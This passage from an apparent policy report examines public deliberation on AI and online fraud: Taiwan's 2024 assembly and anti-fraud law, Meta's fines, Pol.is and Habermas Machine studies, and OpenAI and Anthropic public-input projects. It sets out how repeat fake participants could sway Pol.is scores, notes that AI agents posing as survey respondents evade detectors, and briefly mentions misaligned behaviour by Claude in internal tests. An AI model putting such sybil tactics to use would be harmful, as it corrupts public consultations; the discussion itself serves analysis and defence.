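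The result on penalties was clearer. After the discussion, 85.5 per cent of participants wanted substantial fines for platforms that misused AI, down from 89.9 per cent before it. An ordinary opinion survey would have given the government much the same answer, so the deliberation added little on this point.

The assembly lowered participants' support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms from 83.1 to 55.6 per cent in a single afternoon. This drop is the best evidence that participants were weighing the options rather than approving whatever the ministry proposed. Support for most other measures fell by a few points, which suggests that people became more cautious as they learned more.

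The official report lists no survey question on whether platforms should verify who pays for an advertisement or compensate scam victims. The closest thing to a public verdict on verification is a remark Tang made soon after the event, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*. Tang said that, on advertising, the citizens favoured "digital signature" (a cryptographic proof of who placed the ad) and more oversight of large platforms.

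### What was under way before the assembly met

Taiwan already had a narrower version of the law's central rule. In October 2023 Taipei Times reported that platforms had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice. The fine was NT$120,000 for each violation, rising to NT$600,000 after the fifth. Taipei Times also reported that regulators had met Google and Meta that March and planned a system in which the public would report scam advertisements and the platforms would remove them.

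Advertiser verification wasn't new either. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第11屆第1會期業務報告* (2024), a slide presentation to parliament, includes a plan to require digital signatures for online investment advertisements. Its figures run to 4 March, so the ministry almost certainly had the plan before the citizens met. Google began verifying advertisers worldwide in 2020 and introduced a stricter scheme for financial advertisers in Taiwan in 2022, according to the financial news site cnyes.

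The digital ministry was also under pressure to act. Its April 2024 report on blocking fraud quotes an earlier complaint that the national anti-fraud plan mentioned the digital ministry only ten times and the interior ministry 127 times. The complaint came with a demand for quarterly reports on the digital ministry's work against scams.

The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The bill was part of a package that also covered prison sentences, parole and police surveillance (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*). Several ministries would have struggled to write all of that in seven weeks, so they had very probably started before the assembly on 23 March.

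The table compares the proposals with the law and its detailed rules. A draft from before the assembly would be better evidence, but the earlier rules and plans at least show which ideas the government already had.

| Measure | Before the assembly | Support after discussion | The law and its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of scam advertisements | 24 hours, for investment advertisements | No question reported | 24 hours, for scam advertisements in general |
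| Verification of advertisers | Planned for investment advertisements | No question reported | Required |
| Larger fines for platforms | NT$120,000 to NT$600,000 per violation | 85.5%, for misuse of AI | Up to NT$25 million for late removal |
| Labels on AI-made content | No rule on record | 88.4%, for automatic labels | Required for AI-made images of people in advertisements |
| Suspension of harmful AI systems until reviewed | No rule on record | 83.5% | No matching rule on record |
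| Independent citizen oversight of fact-checking | No rule on record | 79.4% | No matching rule on record |
| Disclosure of algorithms | No rule on record | 55.6% | No matching rule on record |

The assembly's most likely contribution to the law is the requirement to label deepfakes. Participants strongly supported labels, and the bill that followed required platforms to disclose when advertisers used AI-made images. But deepfake advertisements were already notorious, and the ministry could easily have thought of labels on its own. In its report, the ministry claims only that the assembly's results correspond to the cabinet's draft, which would be just as true if officials had written the clause in February, before the assembly met.

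The ministry's rules on verifying identity let a platform choose among several methods, including a digital signature, a one-time password, a bank-account check and a video call. The ministry therefore adopted digital signatures less firmly than Tang's remark might suggest.

The law omitted some of the assembly's proposals, including independent citizen oversight of fact-checking, which nearly four in five participants supported. That was the proposal that would have given the public a continuing role. The government mostly adopted measures that added to its own powers over the platforms.

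### Which companies the law covers, and what they have paid

Parliament passed the bill on 12 July 2024 (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). The cabinet's version required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan whom the authorities could hold responsible, and allowed the government to limit a platform's bandwidth or block it after severe breaches. Platforms would also have to verify advertisers and disclose their identities, according to the European chamber of commerce in Taiwan (ECCT, 2024, *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures*).

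In September the ministry applied the law to four companies: Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. The date and names come from *TMT 2025* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a legal guide whose first author, Jaclyn Tsai, is the former minister who helped start vTaiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs counted six platforms, because Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. The 24-hour deadline took effect on 30 November. *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024) gives the maximum fine for missing it as NT$25 million, more than forty times the maximum under the 2023 rules.

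All the fines below fell on Meta.

| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | NT$1 million | Failure to disclose who placed and paid for advertisements, on two occasions |
| 30 June 2025 | NT$15 million | Further breaches, after the interior ministry referred 23 cases |
| 21 August 2025 | NT$2.5 million | Failure to remove scam advertisements within 24 hours |
| August 2026 | NT$5 million | Breach of the rule on disclosing AI-made or deepfake images of people |
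| August 2026 | NT$5 million | Breach of the duty to deal with scam advertisements |

The May fine was the first under the law, according to Taipei Times, which later reported the size of the second. TVBS News reported the number of cases behind it. The August 2025 fine, described in TVBS News' *Meta fined NT$2.5 million for ad removal delay* (2025), followed complaints from Taipei's city government. The city had sent Meta paper notices every day or two since May, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*.

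SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*, from September 2026, reports the two latest fines and Meta's reply that it had dealt with more than 99 per cent of reported links within 24 hours. Even if Meta's figure is correct, a fair number of removals could still be late. The ministry notifies platforms of more than 20,000 pieces of fraudulent content a month. If nine in ten were on Meta's platforms, 1 per cent of those would be about 180 a month.

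The fines in the table total NT$28.5 million, or roughly US$900,000, about what Meta earns worldwide in a few minutes. The day after Meta's reply, opposition legislators called the penalties too light. In SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, they put the average at NT$31,000 a case and asked the ministry to use the maximum of NT$100 million. They had an interest in making the government look weak, and their average depends on what counts as a case. The June 2025 fine, for example, came to about NT$650,000 for each of the 23 referrals. But their point about incentives was fair, because a company that sells millions of ads can treat fines of this size as a running cost.

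### How far scam advertisements have fallen

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that high-risk investment advertisements fell from a peak of 77,484 a week in 2024 to an average of about 388 a week in June 2026. Advertisements that impersonated somebody fell from a peak of 38,139 a week to about 670. Most of the fall in impersonation advertisements had happened by June 2025, when Taipei Times reported the ministry's count of fake celebrity advertisements as fewer than 1,000 a week, compared with more than 30,000 in May 2024.

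The figures come from the ministry's own software, which has scanned advertising platforms since December 2023. They cover only what the software recognises as a likely scam, and scammers have a strong incentive to change their methods to avoid detection. A ministry official acknowledged in 2025 that the tactics kept evolving. Comparing the worst week of 2024 with an average month in 2026 also exaggerates the change. The ministry both enforces the law and measures the result, so an independent audit would be useful, but none is on record.

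Reports from the public are less encouraging. Between the end of September 2024 and mid-July 2026, people sent in about 1.1 million reports, and the authorities confirmed fraud in 542,082 of them, or some 25,000 a month. The scan's latest counts amount to fewer than 5,000 advertisements a month. Both figures can be right, because the reports also cover other kinds of fraudulent content and the monthly average includes the worse months of 2024. The fall of 98 or 99 per cent applies to two kinds of advertisement, not to online fraud as a whole.

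Scammers still seem to be trying, judging by the companies' own numbers. Meta told the Ministry of Digital Affairs that it had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or nearly 90,000 a week. If both Meta's count and the ministry's are about right, the platforms now catch most scam advertisements before the ministry's scan finds them. That would be a success for the law, although Meta began counting months before the law existed.

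Estimates of the money saved are weaker still. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an article from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, reports that online scam losses halved in the first year of the wider anti-fraud campaign, saving nearly US$700 million a month. That would leave losses at nearly US$700 million a month, about three times the average of roughly US$220 million implied by the opposition legislators' two-year total of NT$164.3 billion, so at least one figure must be wrong. Neither isolates the effect of the advertising rules, since the campaign also involved banks, telecoms companies and the police.

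### Random selection, ministry ownership and a bill already moving

Unlike vTaiwan, the assembly was run by a ministry and selected its participants at random. It also took place when a bill was probably already being written. This case alone cannot show which of these three features mattered. In the Uber case, parliament also raised the fines on a large foreign company, although volunteers had run the survey and its participants had chosen themselves, so Taiwan evidently did not need random selection or a ministry's assembly to bind a powerful company.

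Random selection made the result easier to defend. Meta could hardly dismiss 447 people drawn mostly by lot as its competitors, while Uber's critics had included taxi drivers with an obvious stake in the outcome. A defensible result is especially useful for rules on online content, where governments face accusations of censorship, and Tang cited Taiwan's internet freedom as the reason for asking the public. But there is no sign that random selection changed a vote in parliament.

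The digital ministry, which paid for the assembly, had the power to act on its results. Its minister stood beside the premier when the cabinet announced the bill, and Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that the ministry supervises advertising platforms under the act. vTaiwan's volunteers, by contrast, had to persuade agencies to listen, and after 2018 few did. However, a cabinet statement from November 2024 describes the interior ministry as responsible, together with other ministries, for getting the anti-fraud laws written and passed, so the assembly's sponsor was not the main author of the package.

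The existing momentum is the most plausible explanation. A bill in progress can still fail, as vTaiwan's online alcohol bill did after a change of government. Taiwan also changed presidents eleven days after the cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill, but the same party stayed in power and the new cabinet made fraud a priority. According to the cabinet, party groups on both sides of parliament supported the laws. Scams had cost many voters money, and few politicians wanted to defend the advertisements.

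This supports the objection that the assembly legitimised a decision already taken. The government had the removal deadline and the plan to verify advertisers before it consulted anyone, and it chose the questions. Participants' trust in the digital ministry rose by about nine points, to 68 per cent, during the assembly, which the ministry had commissioned.

One reasonable defence of holding the assembly is that public backing has its own value and the government took a risk in seeking it. If support for fines had collapsed, as support for disclosing algorithms did, the bill would have been harder to justify. But public backing does not make the citizens the source of the law, and the risk was small, since nearly nine in ten of them already wanted substantial fines before the discussion began.

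## What experiments show about agreement reached with these tools

Nine months after the assembly on scam advertising, vTaiwan's volunteers held a workshop in Taipei on how Taiwan should regulate AI, and two researchers compared participants' opinions before and after the discussion. Others have run larger trials since 2023, some using language models to draft the statements or represent the participants. Most of these studies found that participants' views moved closer together or that they came to think more highly of the process. But participants agreed most easily on wording that left the hard choices open, which makes their agreement difficult to turn into a rule.

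### The Taipei workshop on AI regulation

vTaiwan organised the workshop with the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet domain names, to gather input for a proposed basic law on AI. By 17 December 2024, 104 people had voted in a Pol.is survey, which sorted them into five opinion groups. Three days later, 44 people who had signed themselves up came to the workshop. Some had voted in the survey and some had not. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe what happened next. The organisers picked the five statements that had divided the online voters most. Participants rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and rated it again.

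On the statement that AI developers must be accountable for harm caused by AI content, the "consensus index" rose from 0.44 to 0.47. Yang and Bachmann define this index in two ways. Their account of the method makes it the share of answers that match the majority opinion. The caption to their results gives a formula instead:

consensus index = 1 / (1 + standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread. By this formula, it fell from about 1.27 to 1.13 on a scale that spans four points.

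Probably only about 32 people rated the statements both times. Yang and Bachmann report that 53.1 per cent changed their rating of another statement, and 17 out of 32 is the only fraction that gives that percentage in a group of 44 or fewer. If about as many people rated the statement on accountability, two or three of them moving from strong disagreement to neutral could account for the whole change. On the other definition, one person would be enough, since 14 of 32 is 0.44 and 15 of 32 is 0.47.

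A change this small can't show that the discussion built consensus. No comparison group rated the statements twice without discussing them, and Yang and Bachmann report no test of whether chance could explain the difference. Participants also watched the votes come in on a screen, which the researchers acknowledge may have drawn people towards the prevailing view. The researchers had also helped design the method they were evaluating.

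The index also doesn't measure which way people moved. The largest reported shift was on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, where the average rose from −0.17 to 0.69, yet the index rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, participants moved closer together and slightly against the proposal. The spread of answers shrank by a quarter, while the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34. Support for disclosing algorithms had also dropped sharply at the assembly that March. Because the two groups came together in different ways, the drop in support in both is more informative than either result alone.

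### Rules for AI assistants in two weeks

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project that asked members of the public to help write rules as well as rate statements. The project produced three policies for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans, recruited to match the census. Recruitment cost between $9,544 and $12,000 per policy.

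A first group of 250 or 300 people learned about the topic on Remesh and answered open questions. Software ranked each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turned the top answers into draft clauses. Experts revised the draft, a second group commented on it, and a new group of 1,000 voted. The medical policy won 75 per cent support, the vaccine policy 78 per cent and the policy on wars 81 per cent. Support was at least 70 per cent in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education or party.

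That is a strong result for a subject as divisive in the United States as vaccines. But the quarter of voters who did not support the medical policy could have shared a single objection and still been spread evenly across ages and parties. Pol.is, which groups people by opinion rather than demographics, might have put them in a group of their own and given the policy a lower score. The voters also did not see a rival text, so nobody knows whether a policy written by experts alone would have done as well. The project's lead author worked for Remesh, and the organisers chose which clauses went into the first draft.

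*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder test of the method, with groups from opposing sides of an actual conflict. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They agreed on joint statements, including demands to world leaders, with at least 84 per cent support on each side. All the participants already worked for peace, so the result can't be extended to the two societies as a whole.

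### A language model as mediator

Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could write statements of common ground better than a person. Its system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who saw reasoned discussion as the basis of legitimate politics. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice election based on those predictions picks the winner. The participants criticise the winning statement, the system revises it, and they choose between the old version and the new. A round takes about 15 minutes.

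The experiments involved 5,734 participants. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the original paper by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, reports that participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. The margin was modest, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56 per cent. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the original team found the same convergence on certain topics in a sample that matched the British population.

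Participants never spoke to one another, because everything went through the machine. This protects shy people from loud ones, but as with Pol.is, nobody can question an opponent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also relays an objection by the critic Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues warn that the same procedure in a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", and they do not intend the system to make binding policy on its own. Their caution deserves weight because several of them built the machine.

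### Whether the losing side accepts the result

A binding rule needs the cooperation of people who opposed it, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. The study recruited 181 American online workers and gave them three proposals, on a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants. The announced decision always went against the participant's vote.

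Some participants first gave a 45-minute interview to an AI interviewer. Some saw an interactive map of other people's predicted views, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. Others did both or neither. People who saw the map trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, which is enough to move an average person to about the 76th percentile. Their willingness to comply rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their support for the policies did not measurably change.

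The map raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had also given the interview, much less than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat harder. If they are right, a consultation that requires more of people may leave the losing side less satisfied. The decisions were also fictitious, so participants could say they were willing to comply without having to do so.

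### AI agents that speak for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) let AI agents take people's places in the discussion. Each of 746 Americans used three methods to help divide an AI-safety budget among four priorities. They rated joining the discussion themselves at 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy at 6.1. The other members of the discussion were always AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment shows how satisfied people were with the process, not what a group of humans would have agreed on.

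The team had first tried discussions that ended in a written policy. In 1,000 trials, agents representing simulated people discussed how to govern large groups of AI agents that act together. Every trial ended as early as possible because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another, and the agents disagreed. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) similarly reports that groups of simulated people reached full agreement more often than the human groups they were imitating, at least on that kind of task. A ministry that consulted simulations instead of the public would probably find more consensus than exists.

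### Who takes part, and for how long

Nobody collected demographic data at the Taipei workshop, so its 44 participants can't be compared with Taiwan's population. When the subject is AI, open sign-up may also favour people who like it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, describes a study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate. If a regulator used such a tool to consult on AI, some of the technology's strongest critics would stay away. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who already used AI and thought well of it were more satisfied with all three processes.

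Even when turnout is large, each person may contribute little. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the votes in 119 Pol.is conversations. The median first visit lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5 per cent of participants could be shown to have returned. The median participant voted on 15 per cent of the available statements where organisers kept admitting new ones, and on 93 per cent where the list was short and nearly fixed. Letting the list grow can therefore cover more statements, but with a less complete record of opinion on them.

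Random selection reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, as the 2024 assembly showed. Paid online panels are self-selected too. Konya's team matched its samples to the census, but all the participants were people who answer surveys for money.

### Why agreement is easy to find

Statements on Pol.is usually draw more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff found that this was true of 81.7 per cent of statements with at least ten outside votes. A report that presents a handful of widely supported statements as a breakthrough should therefore also include the results for the rest.

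The software may contribute to this, because its weighting favours popular statements. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supports is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone rejects, if the two divide the groups equally. After 30 votes each, it is 961 times as likely. Participants who see mostly agreeable statements might then write more like them. Gelauff can't say how much this matters, but a programming error made Pol.is show statements with equal probability between March 2025 and July 2026, so a researcher could compare conversations from that period with the others.

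The opinion groups are also less reliable than they look in a report. When Gelauff recalculated them from the final votes in 112 conversations, the number of groups differed in 42. Neither number is necessarily wrong, because the software updates its groups continuously and the result depends on the sequence of updates. But outsiders can't reproduce the groups exactly from the exported data. If a regulator's rule depended on agreement in every group, a company could challenge the result because outsiders couldn't check it.

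Vague wording makes agreement even easier. Pol.is limits a statement to 140 characters, which is enough for a principle but rarely for a definition and its exceptions. Konya's medical policy hints that support may fall as wording becomes more precise. The most popular of its 11 clauses, with 81 per cent support, was that an assistant should make clear that it is not a doctor. A clause that ranked five kinds of medical source by trustworthiness got 64 per cent. The comparison is only suggestive because the clauses differ in more than precision, but people can agree that sources should be good and still disagree about which is best.

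### How an organised group could distort the result

Pol.is recognises participants mainly by a cookie, a small file in the browser. This makes it easy to take part, but someone who deletes the cookie can return as a new participant, as many times as they like. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the analysis because of doubts about the integrity of the votes.

The scoring method gives a small block of false participants considerable power. Suppose 36 of 40 people in one group and 16 of 20 in another support a statement. Its score is 37/42 × 17/22, or about 0.68. Someone then adds 20 false participants who reject this statement but otherwise copy the smaller group's votes, so the software places them in that group. Support there falls to 16 of 40, and the score falls to about 0.36. Overall support is still 65 per cent, but the statement has probably lost its place near the top. Each false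 participant has to cast only seven votes to be counted. The vTaiwan survey on AI had 104 voters, so 20 more would have been a noticeable but not absurd increase.

Better software can limit the damage from a coalition of real people. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes simulated attacks on a system that selects arguments for a deliberative poll. A coordinated coalition of a quarter of the electorate reduced the system's completeness score from 0.815 to 0.759. The attack was limited because members who endorsed one misleading item together could not also promote others. But this defence works only if the coalition has a fixed number of members, which a site can't guarantee without a way to tell people apart.

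Language models make false participants easier to create. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught crude AI answers, but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a whole respondent with a consistent character. A method that combined several traces left in the agents' behaviour did better, although Wang and colleagues note that instructions to the agent can hide any single trace. Pol.is would be harder to protect than a survey with written answers, because a participant who only clicks leaves no text to examine.

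Honest participants may also use language models to write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that, in experiments with paid respondents, language model use depended more on the recruitment site than on whether people were asked not to use them. People with a stake in a policy may take more care, but a company with a stake also has more reason to cheat.

If agents officially represent people, gaining influence no longer requires a false identity. Anthis's team ran nearly 6,000 simulated budget discussions and varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less. They also had more influence when they asked for exact figures or spoke later, and the choice of model mattered too. A lobbyist who knew this could instruct an agent better than an ordinary citizen could, without breaking any rule. In the study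 with human participants, 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

Identity checks would stop most false accounts. They would also discourage people who don't want the government to know their opinions, and they wouldn't stop a company from asking its staff to take part.

### From a popular clause to an enforceable one

Under one clause in Konya's medical policy, the assistant should help the user call the emergency services immediately if a situation is urgent and life-threatening. The clause had 79 per cent support. It may not be a consensus statement in the strict sense, because Konya's team grouped people by demographics, but few people would object to it. A regulator would have to make several more decisions before it could enforce the clause.

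| Decision | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether it applies to every chatbot, only to medical ones, or only to the largest developers |
| Threshold | How likely an emergency must be before the assistant has to act |
| Test | Who writes the trial conversations, in which languages, and what share the assistant must pass |
| Deadline | Whether "immediately" means the first reply, and how long a company has to repair a system that fails |
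| Penalty | Whether a failure brings a fixed fine, a share of revenue or an order to withdraw the product |
| Exceptions | What happens if the user is writing a novel or has already called an ambulance |

The threshold alone can change what the rule does. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million health conversations a month, and one in 1,000 of them, or 10,000, is a real emergency. A cautious setting catches 99 per cent of the emergencies but also raises the alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. A stricter one catches 90 per cent and raises a false alarm in 0.5 per cent. Both settings fit the clause, and the 79 per cent who supported it did not choose between them. The cautious setting finds 900 more emergencies a month but raises about 450,000 more false alarms. Some of the users who received those would call an ambulance they did not need, and others would learn to ignore the warning.

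They might have disagreed, judging by the support for another clause in the same policy. That clause required the assistant to ask the user straight away when it was unclear whether there was an emergency. Support for it was 67 per cent, 12 points lower.

Parliaments routinely leave such details to regulators with doctors and engineers on staff, so it would be unfair to blame the public for leaving them open. Konya and colleagues accept that an implementable policy needs "tighter" language, with clear definitions and careful handling of loopholes, and they propose further public dialogues to work on it. Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) say in *Conversation Networks* that vTaiwan already has a suitable stage for this, the face-to-face meetings that turn points of agreement into practical recommendations. But fewer people attend those meetings, and those who do usually include the affected companies.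 The wording that matters most in court may then have the least public support. Something similar happened with vehicle registration in the Uber case.

A consultation could ask people about the trade-offs directly. Anthis's participants had budgets, so they had to give something up, and Fulay's had to take a position on a wage of $30 an hour rather than on fair wages in general. For the emergency clause, organisers could show half of a random sample the cautious setting, with its false alarms, and the other half the stricter one. Agreement would probably be lower, but a regulator would learn more.

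### Whether an authority would obey

None of these studies tested whether an authority follows the result. Fulay's team wrote the decisions in advance, and Anthis's participants divided hypothetical money. The Taipei workshop concerned a real bill, but Yang and Bachmann measured participants' opinions, not what officials did with them.

A regulator willing to be tested could deposit its draft rule with an independent body before a consultation, so that anyone could later compare the draft with the public's proposals and the final text. Ten or twenty such comparisons would be much better evidence of whether consultation changes rules than vTaiwan's list of successes.

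Such a test would also show how people behave when the outcome matters. Nobody had much reason to rig these experiments, but a developer facing an expensive new duty would have reason to rig a process that could impose it. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would still deliberate in good faith when the political stakes were real, and whether they would trust the Habermas Machine enough for it to survive a political fight.

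## What AI companies and Taiwan's government did with public input on AI

Since 2023, the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked about a thousand people how AI models should behave. Anthropic put one principle from its exercise into a product, and OpenAI announced changes to its published rules. Both companies kept the final decision. Taiwan consulted the public on a general AI law and passed it in 2025, but the law places almost no duties on the companies that build AI models.

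### What vTaiwan's volunteers delivered to OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. One team brought vTaiwan together with Chatham House, a British policy institute, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team wanted to link deliberations so that the results of one would shape the questions for the next. The team thought AI changed too quickly for a single consultation to stay useful.

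The team signed up 528 people internationally, 327 young people through a Chatham House network, and 212 people in Taiwan, but reported that only "700+" took part online. It recruited through newsletters, social media and personal contacts. Of the international group, 52 per cent lived in Britain and about half worked in or around AI. The team defended this mix by citing vTaiwan's principle of getting the right "voices in the room". That principle suits a dispute over taxis, where organisers can list the parties, but it is less suited to chatbots because almost everyone has a stake in how they behave.

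The international group discussed an open question about priorities for governing AI, and 307 of its 389 statements drew at least 70 per cent agreement. The young people discussed a harder question, whether an AI should change its answers on subjects such as women's rights to suit local culture or law, and only 2 of their 51 statements reached that level. Narrow questions seem to reduce agreement, but the participants matter too. The Taiwanese group discussed the same question as the young people and agreed on 43 of 75 statements. People from one country may find it easier to agree on how far an AI should respect local custom.

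The young people's votes would have been difficult to turn into a rule. They voted 207 to 55 against the idea that ChatGPT should answer questions about women's rights differently from country to country, but 144 to 106 in favour of AI tools reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries. OpenAI would have had to decide what to do where the two conflict. The team also had Claude, Anthropic's model, summarise this discussion, and the summary understated the opposition. It listed 203 disagreements across all its themes, fewer than the 207 against the women's rights statement alone.

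About 40 people in Taiwan then met in person. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they could not agree on who should. In the international group, 75 voters supported legislation to make AI use transparent and 6 opposed it. Both groups asked for an outside authority, which OpenAI could not have provided by editing its own rules.

OpenAI was free to ignore the pilot's results. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot lacked the "robust decision-making end point" that parliament provides in Taiwan. They sent the results to OpenAI and spoke at its event for grant recipients, which OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) records. In their original proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House also planned to present the findings to leaders at that year's AI summit in Britain.

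No OpenAI rule on record came from the project, and Devine and colleagues name none. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a later update to OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, still described broad public input as something the company wanted to consider in the future. The project may have influenced OpenAI's staff informally, but outsiders cannot check this. Devine and colleagues had proposed a follow-up that would give participants some limited power over one concrete company decision, but there is no sign that OpenAI accepted.

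### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the training then rewards similar answers. Changing the text can therefore change how the model behaves, so the public could influence a model by writing principles for it. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic conceded that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, with "little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

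*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that a survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, although the two opinion groups in the paper add up to 1,094. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in a trial run. Participants used a version of Pol.is that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

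Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed some statements that a constitution could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That was a sensible technical judgement in 2023, but it limited the public's requests to what the researchers considered feasible.

The researchers then ranked the statements by their Pol.is score and took the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement can reach that score only if at least 72 per cent of each group agree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates the protection it gave the smaller group. However, a minority spread across both groups could still have been outvoted on every statement.

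Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same.

| Measure | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
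| Social bias in nine areas | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The two ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100, so raters found Anthropic's own version slightly more harmless. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant and treat the two models as equivalent in their summary. The lower bias is more notable, and was greatest for disability, which the public's constitution specifically mentioned.

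The experiment's results support the conclusion that ordinary people can write principles that reduce a model's bias on one test without making it less capable. Tang later claimed much more, saying in a PDIS transcript that Anthropic showed that the constitution written by its top researchers "pales in comparison" with the public's.

The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less closely than the company's model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. People evidently want some things from an AI, such as impartiality, that a developer would miss if it tried to represent them by copying their opinions.

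The main obstacle to making a public constitution binding is that the researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its principles, so they inferred it from differences in behaviour. They also let the model resolve conflicts between principles, though they write that such choices need much more human input. A regulator could order a company to use the public's text, but would need a reliable test of whether the resulting model complied.

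### How much of the public's text reached Claude

Anthropic used one of the public's principles in its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. The models' technical document, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, credits the experiment for a new principle that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those the company had published in May 2023.

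Huang and colleagues estimated that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. If so, roughly 47 of the public's 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, and the company adopted one of them. Even so, there is a documented path from a statement on Pol.is to a commercial model, and Recursive Public has none. The adopted principle was also easy to accept, because it came with evidence of lower bias and did not obviously conflict with the company's interests.

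In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with the 79-page *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which thanks external reviewers and names several Claude models among its contributors. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the document does not mention the public experiment and uses none of its lessons. The second claim is hard to be sure of, since ideas about fairness or accessibility could have survived in other words. But Anthropic has not shown which of the public's ideas it kept, so outsiders cannot trace them.

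Anthropic has also begun consulting scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). One session, on how mentors help people to act well under pressure, led researchers to test a tool that Claude could use during a task to remind itself of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though pausing to use the tool, rather than the reminder itself, may explain part of the effect.

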